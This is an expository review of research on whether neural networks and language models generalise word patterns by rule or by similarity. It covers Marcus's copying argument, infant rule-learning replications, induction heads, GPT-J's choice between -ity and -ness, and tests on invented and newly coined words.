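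The fixed position made a large difference when L-shaped verbs were scarce. When they made up 10% of the training verbs, which is close to their natural share, the three designs with fixed labels produced the right stem for 68% to 75% of the forms of held-out L-shaped verbs, compared with 57% and 40% for the two designs with numbered labels. How the labels' content was represented mattered much less. When L-shaped verbs made up 90% of the training verbs, all five designs reached about 90% on them, but their accuracy on the stems of ordinary verbs, which are the regular verbs of Spanish, fell to around 30%. These networks' accuracy therefore depended on how common a pattern was rather than how regular it was.

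Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues also report that the designs with fixed labels recovered the L shape as a structure, because a statistical procedure grouped "I put" with the subjunctive forms. This is weak evidence because, before grouping the forms, the researchers left the accuracy scores of the seven L-shaped forms unchanged and subtracted each of the other five scores from 1. A network with 70% accuracy on every form would get 0.7 for the seven and 0.3 for the five, so it would pass the test without distinguishing between them. Accuracy on held-out stems is better evidence of learning.

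The researchers then used 15 invented verbs that Nevins, Rodrigues and Tang had given to 107 Spanish speakers in 2015. Each verb has two stems, such as *bus-* and *but-*. The speakers had seen two forms of each verb and supplied a third. The table shows how often the speakers, and networks trained with 10% L-shaped verbs, chose the stem that the L-shaped pattern requires.

| | "I" form of the indicative | Subjunctive forms |
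|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Two designs with numbered labels | 47–50% | 47–50% |
| Three designs with fixed labels | 0–4% | 79–88% |

All five designs had a higher overall score than the speakers, but none had the same profile. The designs with numbered labels did about as well as choosing between the two stems at random. Those with fixed labels had learned a simpler pattern than the L shape, using one stem for the subjunctive and the other for the indicative. This works for eleven of the twelve forms but fails on *pongo*, the form that makes the L shape unusual. Speakers did slightly better on that form, which is also the most frequent of the L-shaped ones. All the designs did worse on the invented verbs as the share of L-shaped verbs in training rose.

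Some of the invented verbs alternate between *s* and *t* or between *f* and *p*, which no real Spanish verb does. The networks may therefore have failed because the consonant changes were new, regardless of what they had learned about the pattern. The same researchers had found in *Frequency matters* (2024) that transformers tend to make L-shaped verbs regular when their consonant change is rare or absent in training. But unfamiliar consonant changes cannot fully explain the failures of the designs with fixed labels, which handled the same stems well in the subjunctive.

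Linguists also dispute whether speakers have this pattern in their heads at all, so it is uncertain what the networks should have done. Nevins and colleagues took their experiments in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as evidence that speakers do not, and the speakers in the table did choose the L-shaped stem less than half the time. But Cappellaro and colleagues reported in 2024 that Italian speakers are sensitive to the pattern, and O'Neill found in 2025 that when Portuguese verbs lack some of their forms, the missing forms tend to be in the L-shaped set. If Nevins and colleagues are right, the L shape is a leftover of history that speakers memorise verb by verb, and failing to extend it does not make a network a worse model of them. The three designs with fixed labels would still be poor models, because they extended the special stem to the subjunctive of new verbs about three times as often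 as people did.

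## Copying and repetition: rules over variables

Copying is a cleaner test of generalisation than plurals or verb stems because everyone agrees that the output should be the same as the input, even when the input is new. It is also half of the English past-tense rule, which is to copy the stem and add *-ed*. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Gary Marcus, who had led the study of German plurals, argued that the leading neural networks of the time could not learn to copy in general, however long they were trained. He was arguing against the view that networks of simple units can explain the mind without rules or variables.

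### Trained on even numbers, tested on odd ones

Suppose you see 1010 paired with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and have to say what goes with 1111. Nearly everyone Marcus asked said 1111. In *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), he reports that a network with a hidden layer generally gave 1110.

Marcus had earlier run a larger version with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. The network learned to copy all 1,024 strings of ten binary digits when he trained it on all of them, but when he trained it only on those ending in 0 (the even numbers), it changed the final 1 of an odd number to 0. Varying the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples did not help.

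The network's answer is reasonable given its training data. The last output digit was 0 in every training example, so the data support "copy the first nine digits and end with 0" as well as they support "copy everything". Marcus argues that people infer that they should copy everything, while these networks learn to end with 0.

### Why the last digit stays untrained

The reason lies in how training adjusts the weights. Back-propagation, the standard method, changes the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ by

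$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta_j\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of the sending unit, $\delta_j$ is the error signal of the receiving unit and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. For an output unit with target $t_j$ and actual output $o_j$, the error signal is

$$\delta_j = (t_j - o_j)\,o_j\,(1 - o_j)$$

Early in training, a four-digit network with no hidden layer and $\eta = 0.5$ might respond to 1010 with its last output unit at 0.5 instead of 0. The unit's error signal is then −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125. The first input digit is on, so the weight from it to the last output changes by 0.5 × (−0.125) × 1 = −0.0625. The last input digit is off, so its weight to the same output changes by 0.5 × (−0.125) × 0 = 0. Every training number ends in 0, so this second weight still has its random starting value after a million examples. Meanwhile, training has raised the last output unit's threshold until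 the unit stays off. The network can copy the last digit of 1111 only if the untrained weight happens to be large enough to overcome that threshold.

A hidden layer does not change this. The weights from the last input digit now lead to hidden units, but each update is still multiplied by the digit's activity, which is zero, so the weights do not change. For each output unit $j$, $\delta_j$ depends only on that unit's own target and output, so even if the other units have learned to copy perfectly, the equation does not transfer what they learned to the last one. All the outputs influence the hidden units they share, but the last output must still learn its own connections from those hidden units, and it has only learned to stay off. Marcus calls this *training independence*.

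Marcus trained a *simple recurrent network* on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". This kind of network reads a sentence word by word and feeds its previous hidden activity back in as memory. Given "a blicket is a", where *blicket* was a new word, it sometimes predicted *rose* or *tulip* and sometimes made no clear prediction, depending on its random starting weights. Because each word had its own unit, training on 999 words in such sentences would not teach the network to repeat the thousandth.

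Training the unit on another task doesn't help either. Marcus taught one network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary strings (1110 becomes 0001) and to copy only those ending in 0, with an extra input unit to signal which task to perform. The unit for the last digit had been on many times during inversion, yet the network still could not copy 1111. People make such transfers easily. If they are told that W X H becomes H X W and H K X becomes X K H, they infer that S O C becomes C O S, although none of those three letters appeared in the examples.

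### Which networks the argument covers

Marcus defines the *training space* as all inputs made up entirely of feature values that occurred in training. If 1100 was missing from the training set, it is still inside the space, because each of its digits has had that value before. A string with a final 1 is outside. The argument applies to networks that meet all of these conditions:

- several units represent each variable, as ten units represent a ten-digit number;
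- the units take discrete values such as on and off;
- training adjusts each weight separately, from locally available information;
- the task gives every new input its own new output, as copying does.

The claim covers feedforward networks of any depth and simple recurrent networks. It concerns learning, since any such network could copy if someone set its weights by hand, so proofs that large enough networks can approximate any function do not refute it.

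The derivation is strict only when "off" is coded as 0. If it is coded as −1, training does change the weight. *Relations between Variables* says that such networks seem to fail in practice too, but this is an observation, not a proof, and the simplest such network succeeds. A linear network with no thresholds can get the last digit right during training only by giving it a weight of 1, and that weight copies +1 as well as −1. If a threshold is added and both it and the weight start at zero, training changes them by equal amounts, and the output for a final +1 is 0, halfway between −1 and +1.

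A larger change to the encoding avoids the problem entirely. If a single unit represents the whole number by its level of activity, one connection with a weight of 1 copies every number, and the network can learn that weight from a few examples. Marcus accepts this but argues that such a network still uses variables. In his view, the unit is a variable, its activity is the variable's current value, and the connection is an instruction to copy that value.

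Encoding items by shared features can also put new ones inside the training space. In a network with one unit per word, *blicket* activates a unit that has never been trained, whereas in a network whose units stand for sounds, it activates units already trained on *black*, *lick* and *ticket*. This is probably why the 1986 past-tense network could repeat *ploamph* almost perfectly when it only had to copy. Its success at copying such verbs casts doubt on Marcus's suggestion, made in a footnote, that they were outside its training space. Its trouble with *ploamphed* was more likely a failure inside the space, and his proof does not address such failures.

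Marcus doubted that shared features were a general solution. New items often have feature values that no training example had, such as a new number of weights on a balance. Shared features also make it hard to represent several items at once. Suppose *a* is 1010, *b* is 1100, *c* is 0011 and *d* is 0101. Activating *a* and *d* together gives 1111, and so does activating *b* and *c*. A network using this code therefore can't list every word that might come next. If a carefully chosen code did make a network generalise, Marcus thought the credit should go to whoever chose the code.

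### Infants and *ga ti ga*

In an experiment published in 1999, Marcus and three colleagues looked for the same ability in seven-month-old infants, who were too young to have been taught any rules. The infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" from a speech synthesiser. Some heard an ABA pattern, such as *ga ti ga* and *li na li*, and others an ABB pattern, such as *ga ti ti*. The test sentences used only new syllables, as in *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. Each test sentence played from a loudspeaker behind a flashing light for as long as the infant kept looking, up to fifteen seconds. An infant who had picked up the pattern should look longer when a sentence broke it.

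| Experiment (16 infants each) | Familiar pattern | Unfamiliar pattern | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA against ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 |
| ABA against ABB, sounds controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 |
| AAB against ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 |

The test sentences used new syllables, so infants could not succeed by learning which syllable tends to follow which. In the first experiment, however, they could have learned a sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants, since some training sentences had the same sequence as the test sentences. The second experiment prevented this by starting every training syllable with a voiced consonant, so training gave no information about how voiced and unvoiced consonants relate. In the third, both patterns contained a repeated syllable, so infants could not succeed just by noticing a repetition. The researchers concluded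 that infants extract algebra-like rules, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

### What the rival networks contained

*Relations between Variables* counts at least nine models of this result within about a year. Marcus argues that the models that reproduced it contained an operation over variables, even when their designers presented them as alternatives to rules.

Seidenberg and Elman's model, for example, was a simple recurrent network trained with an external signal that indicated whether two syllables were the same. Producing that signal required the rule that the network was supposed to do without. Shultz's network had one input unit for each position in the sentence and represented each syllable by a level of activity (1 for *ga*, 3 for *li*, 7 for *ni*), so a single connection could copy any syllable. Dominey and Ramus built two versions of a network, and only the one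 that could store earlier items and compare them with the current one reproduced the infants' results.

Altmann and Dienes came closest to a real counterexample. They added a second hidden layer to a simple recurrent network and froze the connections between the two hidden layers after training. The network did not immediately predict the last syllable of a new sentence, but it learned new sentences faster when they followed the old pattern. Marcus and Bandi Rao found a case in which the network behaved differently from infants. After *ga ti ga* and then *wo fe wo*, the network did better on *fe wo wo* than on *fe wo fe*, apparently because it had learned something about which syllable comes last. Infants looked longer at *fe wo wo*, as expected if it broke the pattern they knew.

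*Artificial grammar learning by infants* argues that the infants' reaction is perceptual, a simpler explanation that fits much other evidence on how infants get used to stimuli. It reports network simulations that reproduce the results on that basis. This fairly challenges the word "algebraic", since hearing that two sounds are alike may require much less than a general ability to manipulate variables.

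Alhama and Zuidema (2019) surveyed these models and many later ones in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, and judged the debate still unsettled after twenty years. In a 2018 paper, they had suggested approaching it by asking what is built into a model and what the model has learned before the experiment begins. Most of the disputed networks started from random weights, whereas a seven-month-old has been listening to speech for months. In their simulations, a network learned a general identity rule only when they gave it both a suitable built-in memory and earlier practice with new items.

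### Replications with many more infants

The infant result now looks doubtful. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, combined the results of 63 experiments on 1,318 infants and found that infants learned such patterns mainly from stimuli that meant something to them, such as speech or pictures of animals. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the three original experiments.

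Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the ABA–ABB experiment with the original syllables and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked at the familiar pattern for an average of 6.52 seconds and at the unfamiliar one for 6.60 seconds. The syllables were English, and the researchers acknowledge that the foreign speech sounds may have distracted the Dutch infants from the pattern.

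A much larger study, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), has weakened that excuse. It analysed 650 infants aged five to twelve months from thirty laboratories, using syllables made of sounds common to many languages. Again there was no difference in looking time between the patterns, and the data were about thirty times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. At the upper end of the statistical interval, infants looked about 3% longer at the unfamiliar pattern, compared with about 40% longer in the first 1999 experiment. Age, exposure to several languages and testing method made no clear difference, and only one of 31 samples showed an effect.

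The evidence that seven-month-olds learn abstract rules in two minutes is now weak, since an ability that is supposed to underlie grammar should not be this hard to find. However, Visser and colleagues could closely match the original conditions (seven-month-olds with English as their main language, tested by the original method) for only 19 infants. Looking time is also an indirect measure, because an infant might notice a change of pattern without changing how long it looks.

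This barely weakens Marcus's argument about networks, because the derivation doesn't involve infants, and adults do copy 1111 and reverse S O C. But the further suggestion that people have this ability almost from birth has lost support.

### Representations that no one designed

Marcus expected shared features to work only if someone chose them well. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea in *Relational reasoning and generalization using nonsymbolic neural networks*. They represented each item by a long list of numbers, either random or learned from other tasks, and always tested the networks on items held back from training.

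Simple networks learned to judge whether two new items were the same. Recurrent networks learned to complete ABA sequences with new items after seeing only correct examples. A network that had learned to compare single items could then compare pairs by whether the items within each pair matched. With representations from earlier training, the networks needed fewer examples.

In Marcus's terms, all of these items were inside the training space. Every position in the list had taken many different values during training, so no unit had always been off. The result is therefore compatible with his proof, but it removes much of the proof's force, because neither random numbers nor a representation learned from other tasks was designed by someone who knew the answer. Completing ABA also requires a new output for each new input, and his own networks failed on that kind of task.

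### Copying by attention

Transformers went further by changing how information moves. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, a *vector*, and attention lets one position take in information from another. From the vector at the current position the network computes a *query*, which amounts to a description of what to look for. From every available position it computes a *key*, to be matched against the query, and a *value*, which is what that position will pass on. With $q$ for the query and $k_j$ for the key at position $j$, the share of attention that goes to position $j$ is, leaving out a scaling factor,

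$$\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot k_m}}$$

If one position matches with a score of 5 and ten others score 0, the matching position gets 148.4 / 158.4, or about 94%, of the attention. An *attention head* does this calculation, and its output here is nearly a copy of whatever the matching position holds.

In an attention head, the keys and queries can depend on a token's position or its neighbours rather than on which token it is. The head can then complete an ABA pattern with any token by fetching the item two places back. It also uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns at one place in a sequence applies at the others. Training still multiplies an error by an activity, as it did in 1998, but no position has its own copying weights. If a transformer read Marcus's digits as tokens, copying in the first nine places would train the weights needed in the tenth. The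 transformer could then learn to copy the last digit too, as people do, but it could instead learn that the last digit is always 0, since the examples fit both rules.

A well-understood example is the *induction head*, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It continues a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Marcus's own sentence, "a blicket is a", shows how it works:

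1. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and adds that token's identity to the current vector. The vector at *blicket* now also carries the information "preceded by *a*".
2. At the final *a*, a head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions "preceded by *a*". The best match is *blicket*.
3. The head copies the identity of the token at that position into the current vector, which raises the probability of *blicket* as the next word.

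Real models split a rare word such as *blicket* into several tokens and repeat the process for each. The mechanism needs two layers because the later head searches for information that the earlier one has written. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small two-layer transformers but not in one-layer ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested for them with repeated sequences of random tokens. These sequences are unlikely to occur in the training text, so a model can predict the repeat only by copying from the prompt.

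The old problem recurs when a token itself is untrained. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found a set of strange tokens, among them the username *SolidGoldMagikarp*, that versions of GPT-3 could not repeat when asked. These tokens were in the vocabulary but had probably appeared in the training text very rarely or not at all. Marcus's derivation predicts much the same failure for a unit that is nearly always off.

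### From tokens to variables

An induction head can't do the infants' task. After *ga ti ga*, *li na li* and *wo fe*, it would search for an earlier *fe*, and there isn't one. The model has to detect that the third item matches the first in each example, then apply that pattern by repeating *wo*.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanisms behind this. They gave open language models prompts with a few ABA or ABB triples of arbitrary tokens, followed by an incomplete triple. To find out what an attention head contributed, they recorded its activity on one prompt, inserted that activity while the model processed another, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

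They describe three stages. Heads in early layers represent a token by its role in the pattern, such as A or B, based on how it relates to its neighbours. Heads in the middle layers work like induction heads, but on roles. The earlier triples followed the pattern A B A, so after A and B these heads predict A. Heads in later layers then find the token that currently fills that role, here *wo*, and pass it to the output.

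A variable in a computer program is a place whose contents can change while the operations on it stay the same. In a pattern of three items, "A" may mean little more than "whatever came first", but it still fits that description. The interventions are better evidence for such a mechanism than correct answers would be, because they show that changing the represented role changes the output.

### Refutation or implementation?

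To decide whether a network replaces rules or merely implements them, Marcus had already proposed asking whether it makes the same predictions as a reasonable symbolic procedure and whether its intermediate states correspond to the steps of that procedure. The mechanism that Yang and colleagues describe meets both criteria fairly well. It assigns roles, works out which role comes next and looks up that role's current value, much as a short computer program would. Marcus also classed a network that slides a single copying unit along a string of digits as an implementation of a symbolic procedure. A transformer similarly uses the same weights at every position. By his standards, these networks support the view that copying arbitrary items requires something like variables.

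Induction heads and role-based heads count against his account of where variables come from. In 1998 he wrote that back-propagation "can never bootstrap its way into detecting correlations between variables", and that only a system with innate symbol-manipulating machinery could extend such rules to everything. Language models are trained by back-propagation, mostly to predict the next token, and nobody built these heads into them.

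Attention looks things up by address and moves their contents intact. Engineers built it into transformers, and the networks Marcus criticised had nothing like it, so his defenders have some grounds for saying that transformers were given most of what he had asked for. But attention is a general operation, and the one-layer transformers had it without developing induction heads. The combination of heads that uses attention to implement a rule had to be learned in training. Whether it is learned also depends on the data, as it did for the small transformers tested with reversed token–role pairings.

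## Invented adjectives in GPT-J and novel words in later language models

The interventions on attention heads show that some language models can extend a rule to arbitrary tokens when the prompt contains examples of it. They do not show how a model handles word patterns it learned in training. Given an invented adjective to turn into a noun, a model might apply a rule or copy how similar known adjectives form their nouns. Hofmann and colleagues investigated which GPT-J does. GPT-J is a language model with about six billion weights that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021.

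### *-ity* or *-ness*

English commonly turns adjectives into nouns by adding *-ity* or *-ness*, as in *availability* and *selfishness*. The choice depends largely on how the adjective ends. In GPT-J's training text, 1,502 different adjectives in *-ish* take *-ness* and none takes *-ity*. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity*, with 11,081 nouns in *-ity* and 1,034 in *-ness*. The pattern is much less consistent for adjectives in *-ive*, which more often take *-ity* (4,508 to 2,438), and those in *-ous*, which more often take *-ness* (2,450 to 1,372). About a third of the nouns in each of these two groups have the less common ending.

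The consistent suffixes, like other highly regular patterns, cannot distinguish rules from similarity, since both accounts predict *friquishness* for the invented adjective *friquish*. The accounts can disagree on *cormasive*, because a rule treats all adjectives with the same ending alike, while the few real adjectives most like *cormasive* may take the less common noun ending.

To find out what each account predicts, Hofmann and colleagues used the Pile, the text GPT-J had learned from. It is public, which is rare for a large model's training data. They extracted its adjective–noun pairs and trained two models on them: the Minimal Generalization Learner, which builds graded rules, and Nosofsky's exemplar model. They trained two versions of each, one that counted each distinct word once (types) and one that counted every occurrence (tokens).

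The researchers then used a program to make up 50 adjectives for each of the four suffixes by recombining letter sequences from real adjectives. Neither these adjectives nor their possible nouns occur in the Pile. The researchers gave GPT-J a prompt such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun", followed by the adjective, and counted the more probable of the two nouns as its choice. Small changes in wording can alter such choices, so they averaged the results over twelve prompts. The table shows how often each model predicted GPT-J's choice.

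| Suffix | Graded rules, types | Graded rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

All four models predict *-ity* for every adjective in *-able* and *-ness* for every one in *-ish*. GPT-J was slightly less regular. It produced *turgeishity* and *prienishity* with one prompt, and about one in nine of its choices for *-able* adjectives was *-ness*. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the two odd nouns to the letters before *-ish*, which are irrelevant to the ending but cannot be completely ignored by a transformer.

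On the two variable suffixes, the exemplar model that counts tokens came closest to GPT-J. *Pepulative* shows why. The rule program's most reliable rule for this adjective adds *-ity* after *-tive*, and most similar adjectives fit that rule, since 88 nouns from adjectives in *-lative* end in *-ity* and only 27 in *-ness*. But one of the closest neighbours is *manipulative*, and *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 times for *manipulativity*. An exemplar model that counts each word once still predicts *pepulativity*, but one that counts every occurrence predicts *pepulativeness*, as GPT-J did, because *manipulativeness* and a few other frequent nouns outweigh the rest.

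### How much the match proves

The figures for invented adjectives are too close to refute the hypothesis that GPT-J forms these nouns by rule, although Hofmann and colleagues conclude that their findings do refute it. For *-ive*, the exemplar model leads the best rule model by 2.6 percentage points, little more than one adjective in fifty, which is not statistically significant. For *-ous*, the lead is 4.6 points, just over two adjectives in fifty, which is significant.

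When both models count types, the result reverses, and the graded rules predicted GPT-J's choices better than the exemplars did for both suffixes. GPT-J therefore resembles a learner that weights its examples by how often they occur, and the evidence for such weighting is at least as strong as the evidence against rules.

The best model fails to predict about three choices in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. Combining the rule and exemplar accounts might do better. Rácz and colleagues found that a mixture of the two fitted people's past tenses better than either alone, and the two kinds of model agreed on only 54% of the variable adjectives, so a mixture has considerable room to improve on either. GPT-J is unlikely to use only this program's rules, but it is harder to tell from these results whether it uses rules at all.

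### Frequent nouns and rare ones

Hofmann and colleagues then used real words to test for a rule behind the regular suffixes. They first checked whether GPT-J had stored individual nouns. For each of 48,995 adjectives with ten different suffixes, they compared its choice with the noun that was more common in the Pile. The two matched 89.5% of the time overall, and 84% of the time even for *-ive*, where the suffix is a poor guide. GPT-J must therefore have retained a good deal about particular words.

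They then took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the log probability it gave to the real noun minus the log probability it gave to the missing one, and compared nouns that occur at most ten times with nouns that occur more than a hundred times. If GPT-J forms the nouns of a class by rule instead of storing them, they argued, frequency should not affect confidence within that class. Confidence was higher for frequent nouns with every suffix and every prompt, including the suffixes that almost always take *-ness*. Hofmann and colleagues infer that GPT-J handles none of the ten classes by rule.

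This rules out a strict dual-route account, but GPT-J could still use a rule as well as stored words. It learned by predicting the next token, so training raises the probability of any word that occurs hundreds of times, whether or not the model could also have built that word by rule. Pinker and Ullman likewise allowed that people may store words they could build by rule. Hofmann and colleagues concede that a model might memorise examples and still generalise only by rule. The frequency test cannot exclude this for the regular suffixes, since an invented word has no frequency in the training data.

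They also found that frequency mattered less for the more regular suffixes, which they consider difficult to explain with rules. An exemplar account can explain it. All the neighbours of an adjective in *-ish* support *-ness*, so GPT-J can be confident about a rare noun without having stored it firmly, while a rare noun from an adjective in *-ive* has some neighbours that support *-ness* and others that support *-ity*.

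But part of the pattern may come from the way they measured it. They expressed the gain in confidence as a percentage of the confidence for rare nouns, which is already higher for regular suffixes. If frequent exposure added two units of confidence to every noun, the gain would be 100% for a suffix whose rare nouns start at two units, but 25% for one whose rare nouns start at eight. The percentage would fall as the suffix became more regular, even though exposure had the same effect on every noun.

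### People count words and GPT-J counts occurrences

Earlier research had concluded that people generalise over types, meaning that they extend a pattern according to how many different words show it. GPT-J appears to generalise over tokens. To test this difference directly, Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for the same invented adjectives. They also gave these choices to GPT-4, a much larger model from OpenAI. The table shows how often each model chose the same noun as most people.

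| Suffix | Graded rules, types | Graded rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% | 96% |
| *-ish* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| *-ive* | 72% | 68% | 76% | 70% | 63.2% | 44% |
| *-ous* | 56% | 52% | 64% | 52% | 50.3% | 40% |

For both variable suffixes, the rule program and the exemplar model matched people more closely when they counted types rather than tokens. GPT-J matched people less closely than either model, and GPT-4 did worse still. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that language models do not abstract from individual occurrences of words to the vocabulary as a whole, and that greater size may even make this worse.

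These results are consistent in direction, but the human judgments used as the standard are not very reliable. Eleven people judged each adjective, and for the variable suffixes they hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they reached 0.10 for *-ive* and 0.05 for *-ous*, compared with 0.90 for *-ish*. If people split six to five over a word, the majority answer is close to random, and no model could predict it reliably. When both count types, the exemplar model leads the rule program by only two adjectives out of fifty for *-ive* and four for *-ous*. GPT-4 trails the same exemplar model by much more, 16 adjectives for *-ive* and 12 for *-ous*.

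People's answers for *-ous* also fit poorly with the idea that they count types. Far more adjectives in *-ous* take *-ness* than *-ity* in the Pile, yet the participants chose *-ity* slightly more often (52.5% of the time). The *-ity* nouns do occur more often in total, about 7.5 million times compared with 5.9 million for *-ness*, because some of them are very common. Hofmann and colleagues suggest other reasons for the preference, such as some speakers treating *-osity* as a single ending. Their participants were also highly educated, while much of the Pile is informal writing from the web.

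The evidence that GPT-4 relies on tokens comes mainly from one suffix, *-ous*. The exemplar model predicted 80% of GPT-4's choices for *-ous* when it counted tokens, compared with 64% when it counted types. For *-ive*, no model predicted more than half. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so the researchers used models trained on the Pile. They also asked GPT-4 which noun it preferred, because they could not obtain its probabilities. This difference in method could account for some of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-J.

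A separate comparison used 2,835 rare English words that people had rated for familiarity. People found words with recognisable parts, such as *precancellation*, more familiar than words without them, but GPT-J gave the words with parts a slightly lower probability. Hofmann and colleagues take this as further evidence that GPT-J does not organise its vocabulary by types. However, familiarity ratings and probabilities measure different things. Someone may find *precancellation* familiar and still think it unlikely to be the next word in a text, and GPT-J was trained to predict the next word.

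The University of Oxford announced the study under the headline *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and memories*, but the detailed evidence concerns GPT-J, a small model that was already far from the best available when the study appeared in 2025. The leading companies do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot fit the same models to it. Researchers could repeat the study on newer models with open training data.

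### From ChatGPT's wugs to nearly perfect plurals

In 2023 Leonie Weissweiler, who also worked on the GPT-J study, and colleagues gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, a version of Berko's test with invented words in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* reports that ChatGPT never did as well as the best human participant or the strongest specialised program. *MORFES* (2026) describes one typical fault as a real-word bias, in which the model replaced the invented word with a frequent real one and inflected that instead. For this reason, *MORFES* tests Greek inflection on real but rare words, although these may still have occurred in the training text.

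Models soon improved on invented words. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of invented nouns in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. They tested 30 nouns and 40 native speakers in each language. People gave the expected plural 84.8% of the time in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish.

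Four of the models (ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral) got every Spanish plural right, and Mistral also got every English one right. BERT, an older model built to fill in missing words, failed almost completely and sometimes answered with unrelated nouns such as "tree". Without BERT, the models did about as well as people in three languages and better in English. Some of the people's English errors were typing slips or stray words such as "yes", so the difference is weak evidence of how well they grasp plurals.

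These scores do not show how the models arrived at the plurals, because the researchers had made most of the nouns by changing the first consonant of a real word. *Mucumber* and *rospital* differ by one sound from *cucumber* and *hospital*, whose plurals are regular, so a learner that copied the nearest real word would do as well as one with a rule. *Sungus* is one of the few nouns where resemblance and the regular rule give different plurals, because it closely resembles *fungus*, whose plural is *fungi*. Both people and models sometimes followed the resemblance and answered *sungi*, which the researchers marked wrong because they expected *sunguses*.

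Pantelidou and colleagues were mainly interested in what makes a language difficult for models. They found that the number of speakers, which they used as a stand-in for the amount of training text, predicted accuracy better than grammatical complexity did. The models did worst on Catalan, which has about eight million speakers. The explanation based on training text is plausible, but four languages are very few for comparing it with the one based on complexity. The best-fitting statistical model also let the effects of speakers and complexity depend on each other, which gave it four adjustable numbers for the language differences, enough to fit any four language averages exactly. Spelling also accounted for many of the Catalan errors. The plural of *fronja* is *fronges*, but both people and models often kept the *j*.

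### Words that speakers coined after training ended

Another kind of test uses new words that people have actually coined. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 recent Korean words and estimated when each first appeared. This let them separate, for each of 21 models, the words that appeared before its training data ended from those that appeared later. Korean speakers coin words in several ways. *Gapbunssa*, which describes a sudden awkward silence, keeps one syllable from each of three words. Others join whole words or combine Korean elements with foreign ones.

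In one task, a model had to define a word, either from the word alone or from the word and one sentence that used it. In another, it received the parts of a word it could not define and had to build the word that speakers had made from them. The table shows five of the models and the year each one's training data ended. The first two columns of results cover only words from after that date.

| Model | Defined from the word alone | Defined with one sentence | Built exactly from its parts |
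|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2021) | 0.1% | 5.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o (2023) | 7.1% | 31.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 25.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 11.2% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.6 sol (2026) | 19.5% | 41.5% | 63.1% |

Given a single sentence, the recent models could define many more words. They also built many words exactly as speakers had, which is hard because the same parts can often combine in several reasonable ways. GPT-5.6 sol matched the speakers' version for nearly two-thirds of the words, about four times as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 sol a later word with its definition and asked how speakers had formed it, the model chose the right process from six options 82.7% of the time.

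The last column includes some older words, and a word may have appeared in a model's training data even if the model cannot define it. Little of the collection postdates the newest models, so they also had far fewer later words to define. Still, the models improved steadily, so it is risky to infer from GPT-J, or even GPT-4, that large models are poor at forming new words. Kim and colleagues did not compare the answers with rule and exemplar models, so their results do not show whether the newer systems also weight known words by their frequency.

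Models can also extend a pattern too far. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", even though "the sleeping cat" means the same thing and is fine. Earlier experiments found that people also avoid putting invented adjectives of this type, which begin with *a-*, before a noun, apparently because they have noticed that such adjectives never occur there. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do the same. Larger models could interpret novel words in unexpected constructions, much as a person understands "a water" as a bottle or glass of it, but even the largest did not avoid the combinations with novel words that people avoid.

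Bonial and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence available in text. A sentence with an unusual combination gives a learner something to interpret, but text has no record of the combinations that writers avoided. Russian speakers, who get stuck on the missing "I" form of certain verbs, may be sensitive to absences of this kind. The models erred on these invented adjectives by generalising more freely than people do, whereas on *-ive* and *-ous* adjectives GPT-J was too strongly influenced by particular words.

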